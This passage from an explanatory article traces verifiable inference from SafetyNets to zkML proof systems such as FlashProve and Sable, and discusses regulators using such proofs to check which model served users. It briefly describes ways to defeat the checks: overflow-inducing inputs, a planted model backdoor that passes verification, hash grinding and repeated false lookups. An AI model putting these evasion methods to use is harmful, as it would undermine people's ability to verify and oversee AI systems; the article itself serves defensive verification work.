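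Ghodsi and colleagues guarded against this by choosing scales at which no value left the range on their validation data. For the noisy digits, the chosen scales left almost 900 times more room than the largest observed value needed. That margin is comfortable for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that inputs designed to cause an overflow will stay in range. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) attacked encrypted networks whose designers had also estimated value ranges from samples. Small changes to harmless images pushed values out of range and corrupted the output for about 47 per cent of the inputs to a CIFAR-10 network. That figure doesn't carry over to SafetyNets, because the encrypted networks replace ReLU with polynomials that become wildly inaccurate outside their range, but SafetyNets shares the weakness of estimating ranges from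 samples. Kern and colleagues fixed it by calculating limits that hold for every possible input. A SafetyNets client knows the weights, so it could do a similar calculation once, before choosing the prime, though worst-case limits would probably leave room for even fewer layers.

### Batches, privacy and the model itself

In theory, going through the weights takes the client about as much work as running the network once, but the measured speed-ups point to more. With 256 inputs, checking was 8 times faster than running the network, so it took as long as running 32 inputs. With 2,048 inputs, it was 82 times faster, so it took as long as running about 25. With fewer than roughly 30 inputs, the client in these experiments would have saved no time, even against the slow baseline.

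This suits a company with an archive of recordings to label, but not a face-recognition lock, because people arrive at a door one at a time and can't be kept waiting for 30 others.

Ghodsi and colleagues left the privacy of the client's inputs to future work. The client also needs the weights, so a company that sells access to a secret model cannot use SafetyNets to show customers that it ran the model correctly. The proof also does not protect against faults in the model itself, including deliberate ones. If whoever trained the network planted a backdoor that makes it accept a certain face, a server that runs the network correctly will still pass every check.

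### The reviews and the case for spot checks

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the SafetyNets paper, published the paper's three reviews. Reviewer 1 found the experiments convincing but asked whether the results would hold on CIFAR-10 and how the method would scale to wider or deeper networks. Reviewer 2 thought the idea was not new but had been adapted well, and wanted to see the accuracy without scaling and rounding, which might also have explained the 75.22 per cent figure.

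Reviewer 3 rated the paper below the conference's acceptance threshold. The reviewer thought it applied known techniques too directly and covered too narrow a class of networks, but objected mainly to its motivation. The reviewer understood the client to want proof that the server had trained a network correctly, and argued that such a client shouldn't care how the training went. The client could ask for the finished network and test it on a small random sample of labelled examples, probably with less work than the protocol takes.

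This criticism does not apply to SafetyNets, because both sides have the trained network from the start and the client wants to know whether the server used it. The suggestion is still worth testing on inference, where the client could pick a few inputs from the batch at random, run the network on them itself, and compare the scores. In the time the SafetyNets client spent on a batch of 2,048 inputs, it could have re-run 25 of them in field arithmetic.

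If the server alters one answer in a batch of 2,048, re-running 25 inputs catches it about 1.2 per cent of the time, while SafetyNets rejects the batch almost every time. The spot check improves quickly as the server alters more answers. It succeeds 22 per cent of the time with 20 altered answers, about 1 per cent of the batch, and 93 per cent of the time with 205. A provider that runs a smaller model on every input will almost certainly be caught on the first input the client re-runs, because the client compares exact scores and not just the chosen labels.

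Reviewer 3's method is therefore better for catching a lazy server. It works with ReLU and with networks of any depth, and the server can use ordinary arithmetic if the client allows for small rounding differences. In ordinary arithmetic, the client could also do far more than 25 re-runs. SafetyNets is worth its restrictions when a single wrong answer can do serious harm. With 25 re-runs per batch, an attacker who changes one result in every batch of 2,048 would get through about 80 batches, on average, before being caught.

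## From SafetyNets to proofs of language-model inference, 2018 to 2026

SafetyNets works only for shallow networks with squaring activations, and only for a client who holds the weights, has a batch of inputs ready and stays online to send challenges. By November 2026 later systems had removed all of these limits, and two of them could prove inference by language models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. But the later systems need a great deal of computing time and, unlike SafetyNets, depend on cryptography.

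Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2018, supports ReLU, which SafetyNets does not. It runs the activations and max pooling inside an SGX enclave, sends the matrix products to a faster processor outside it, and checks the results with Freivalds' method. Both processors are in the same machine, so the traffic in intermediate matrices matters much less. However, the client must again trust a chip manufacturer, whereas the systems below rely on proofs alone.

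### Weights the client never sees

Each matrix check in SafetyNets ends with the client using its own copy of the weights to evaluate their extension at a random point. zkCNN (2021) kept sum-check and GKR but left this evaluation to the prover. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights without sending them. It later sends the extension's value at the random point, with a short proof that this value matches the commitment.

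The most recent systems build their commitments from hash functions. The prover expands the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded values. It then hashes the encoded values in stages down to a short fingerprint. To support a claimed value later, the prover reveals the encoded values at randomly chosen positions, and the verifier checks them against the fingerprint.

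The client no longer needs the weights, so a company can prove claims about a secret model. The client also no longer has to process the weights, so it can save work without a large batch. Keeping the weights secret requires a zero-knowledge proof, because ordinary sum-check messages leak information about them. A zero-knowledge proof masks the messages with random numbers and reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Using such proofs for machine learning is called zkML.

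A client can't tell from a commitment alone which model it refers to. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. If they are secret, the client learns only that the same hidden model produced each answer, unless someone the client trusts has tested that model under the same commitment.

In both 2026 systems, the client also no longer sends challenges. The prover computes each one itself by applying a hash function to everything it has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The prover still cannot learn a challenge before fixing the message it tests, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Unlike in SafetyNets, however, the guarantee depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers and on the prover having limited computing power. A prover with enough computing power could try different messages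 until one produced a challenge that let a false proof pass.

### Tables in place of polynomials

A lookup argument uses a public table instead of the enormous polynomials that kept ReLU and rounding out of SafetyNets. For ReLU on the whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table has the rows (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The prover commits to every input–output pair it used and shows that each one is a row of the table.

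One way of doing this, called LogUp, first turns each pair and each row into a single number with the help of random challenges. Call the pairs a₁, a₂, … and the rows t₁, t₂, …. The prover states how often it used each row, m₁, m₂, …, and proves that

Σ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

at a random α. If every pair is in the table, the two sides are the same function of α. A false pair such as (−1,−1) adds a term to the left side that becomes infinite at a point where nothing on the right does, so the two sides are different functions and agree at only a few values of α. Both sides are sums, and GKR can check sums.

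Rounding works in much the same way. To halve 7 and round down, the prover supplies a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 1. The verifier's equation, 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, uses only addition and multiplication, and a lookup shows that the remainder is 0 or 1. The quotient also needs a lookup, because a cheating prover working modulo 101 could otherwise supply a quotient of 54 and a remainder of 0, since 2 × 54 = 108, which is equivalent to 7. A table that allows only quotients from −25 to 24 prevents this.

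With rounding available, a network can scale its numbers down after every layer. The numbers then stop doubling in length, so the network's depth is no longer a problem. In 2024, zkLLM used lookups for the steps of a language model that aren't additions or multiplications, and kept sum-check for the rest. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), zkLLM handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference.

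Some researchers still prefer to change the network. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, apply GKR with committed weights to a version of the Transformer, the usual design for language models, whose main part uses only polynomials. Its attention step omits softmax, and a separate small network supplies the scaling factors that require division or square roots. The proof does not yet cover a complete inference because it accepts these factors without checking them. In the experiments with trained models, the original networks produced them.

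SafetyNets was probably the first interactive-proof scheme for whole neural networks, but that doesn't show that it influenced later work. Liang and colleagues do cite it, and their protocol is recognisably the same idea with commitments added. Solberg traces the mathematics through GKR and Thaler's 2013 prover to later general-purpose systems, and the related-work section doesn't mention SafetyNets. Sable works backwards from the output to the input, as SafetyNets does, but this approach could have come from GKR in both cases.

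### FlashProve and Sable

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare contributed to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the weights, here about 17 billion. At about the same time, Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai developed Sable, which proves inference by Qwen2.5-32B, a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token.

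The FlashProve measurements in the table appear in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second in batches of 24, 17 for a single request | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
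| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Proving time against inference | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times Solberg's own integer engine |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve needs about a minute for a single request of that length. Much of the speedup comes from doing work only for the weights that a token uses.

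The figure of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the prover processes, not the tokens it certifies. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. In a batch, each request takes about 9 seconds of GPU time, so certifying every token of a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs, or about 77 minutes and 9.4 gigabytes. An optional setting covers all the tokens of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the most likely choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the reply stops.

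Sable also deals with the overflow problem, which SafetyNets left to testing on sample data. Its prime is only 31 bits long, about 2.1 billion, whereas SafetyNets needed 127 bits for four layers of weights. Solberg proves limits for every step of the computation that hold for any input, so no value can wrap around unnoticed. For example, summing 32,768 products of 8-bit integers gives at most about 2²⁹. The prime is too small for soundness, so Sable draws its challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which extends F_p much as the complex numbers extend the reals.

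The lookups posed a similar risk because a 16,384-token proof makes about 700 billion of them, far more than p. In the LogUp equation, p copies of the same false pair add up to p/(α − a), which is zero modulo p, so a cheating prover could repeat a false pair exactly p times and still pass the check. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, fewer than p, and checks each group against its own row counts.

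Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. If someone used Sable unmodified with a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve's commitment has a much higher limit of 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. After that, the provider has to make a new commitment, which takes another 39 minutes.

Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the FlashProve protocol's security in Lean, partly because Claude, the company's own model, had helped build the system, and Claude's choices are hard to audit. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same thing. But the team also wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

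### What the overhead figures compare

These factors are not comparable with the 5 per cent that Ghodsi and colleagues reported. Their baseline was the same network in field arithmetic, while FlashProve's is vLLM, a fast serving program, running Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. The baseline matters a lot in Sable, where a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as inference in Solberg's own integer engine, but about 90 times as long as in SGLang, another fast serving program. Compared with inference in ordinary arithmetic, SafetyNets would probably also be slower by a factor in the hundreds. The newer proofs also do more, covering non-polynomial steps and tying the result to committed weights.

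Both new systems prove an integer version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. On samples of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model in its most likely token at 6.8 or 9.4 per cent of positions, depending on the sample. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7 per cent. This may matter little for quality, since Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The differences matter more for proving, because one changed token changes everything that follows. A provider that serves the ordinary model and proves the integer one will sometimes have no valid proof for an honest answer.

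### Sampling and re-running as rivals

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, uses this mismatch as its main argument for a different design. The provider serves its normal floating-point model and records the intermediate values. Afterwards it proves only a random sample of the steps, each to within a rounding tolerance. If half the computation is wrong, each sampled step has a one-half chance of exposing the cheat. But the provider derives the samples from a hash and could keep trying until it got a convenient set, so ten or twenty samples are too few. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and arrives at 315 samples.

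At that setting, a provider could skip almost half the work on every reply and still pass. Song thinks this is acceptable because realistic forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, make nearly every step wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof require 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also far from FlashProve's scale, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

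Running the model again takes much less computation than producing a proof. A checker who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can repeat a few replies and compare them, or compare fingerprints of the intermediate values, as the TOPLOC method does. Repeating one reply in a hundred adds about 1 per cent to the computation. Song notes that customers of a company with secret weights have none of these things. An inspector might have them if the company agreed to a secure facility for running the checks.

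A regulator could also combine proofs with sampling. Because FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply has gone out, the regulator could have a provider commit to a log of its replies and then demand proofs for a random few. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of the logged replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these, and proving all 300 would take one H100 about 46 minutes. A cheaper model often picks the same next token, so the default one-token check might still miss the swap, and the regulator would want the option that covers whole replies. Sampling makes an overhead of 70 to 95 times manageable.

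### What a regulator could check

The most convincing use of these proofs in governance is to show that customers get the same model that was tested for safety. Outside evaluators currently have no way of knowing this. If an evaluator ran its tests with proofs against a published commitment to the model's weights, anyone could later check that a reply came from the same weights. Constantin also describes regulators checking that a provider's chips serve only approved models.

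Anthropic goes further and suggests that the proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning rules that slow the development of more capable models. According to Razzaq, regulators could use the proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference and so not training a new model. This is much harder to show. A proof establishes that the provider holds a valid record of a computation, but not which chip did the work or what the other chips were doing. If proving each token took 72 times as much computing time as generating it, a data centre that proved every token would spend less than 2 per cent of its computing time on inference, so the regulator would also have to account for the proving. Companies also use inference to generate training data for their next models, and a regulator couldn't tell from a proof whether inference was used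 for this or for serving customers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking the computing that a state declares and making sure that there is no undeclared computing, in known or hidden data centres. Proofs of inference help only with the first task, because a state that trains a forbidden model in secret never submits that computation for proof. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Cryptographic proofs of inference are not a separate layer, though they could strengthen the checks on declared work. Baker and colleagues also warn that even perfect compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.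 Even if a model is exactly the one that passed the tests, it can still behave dangerously in a situation that the tests left out.

In *Beyond Training*, published on 10 September 2026, Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use. The paper labels zkML "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years from use, because it had been demonstrated only on small models and proofs for frontier models needed orders of magnitude too much computation. Less than eight weeks later, FlashProve proved inference for a 400-billion-parameter model, so the first reason no longer holds. The second still holds for anyone who wants a proof with every reply, but much less for occasional checks, so five to ten years now looks too pessimistic for those. A harder problem is that Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

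In *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, surveys verification tools for a possible treaty and judges that none of the technical ones are ready. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would allow the data centres to restart.
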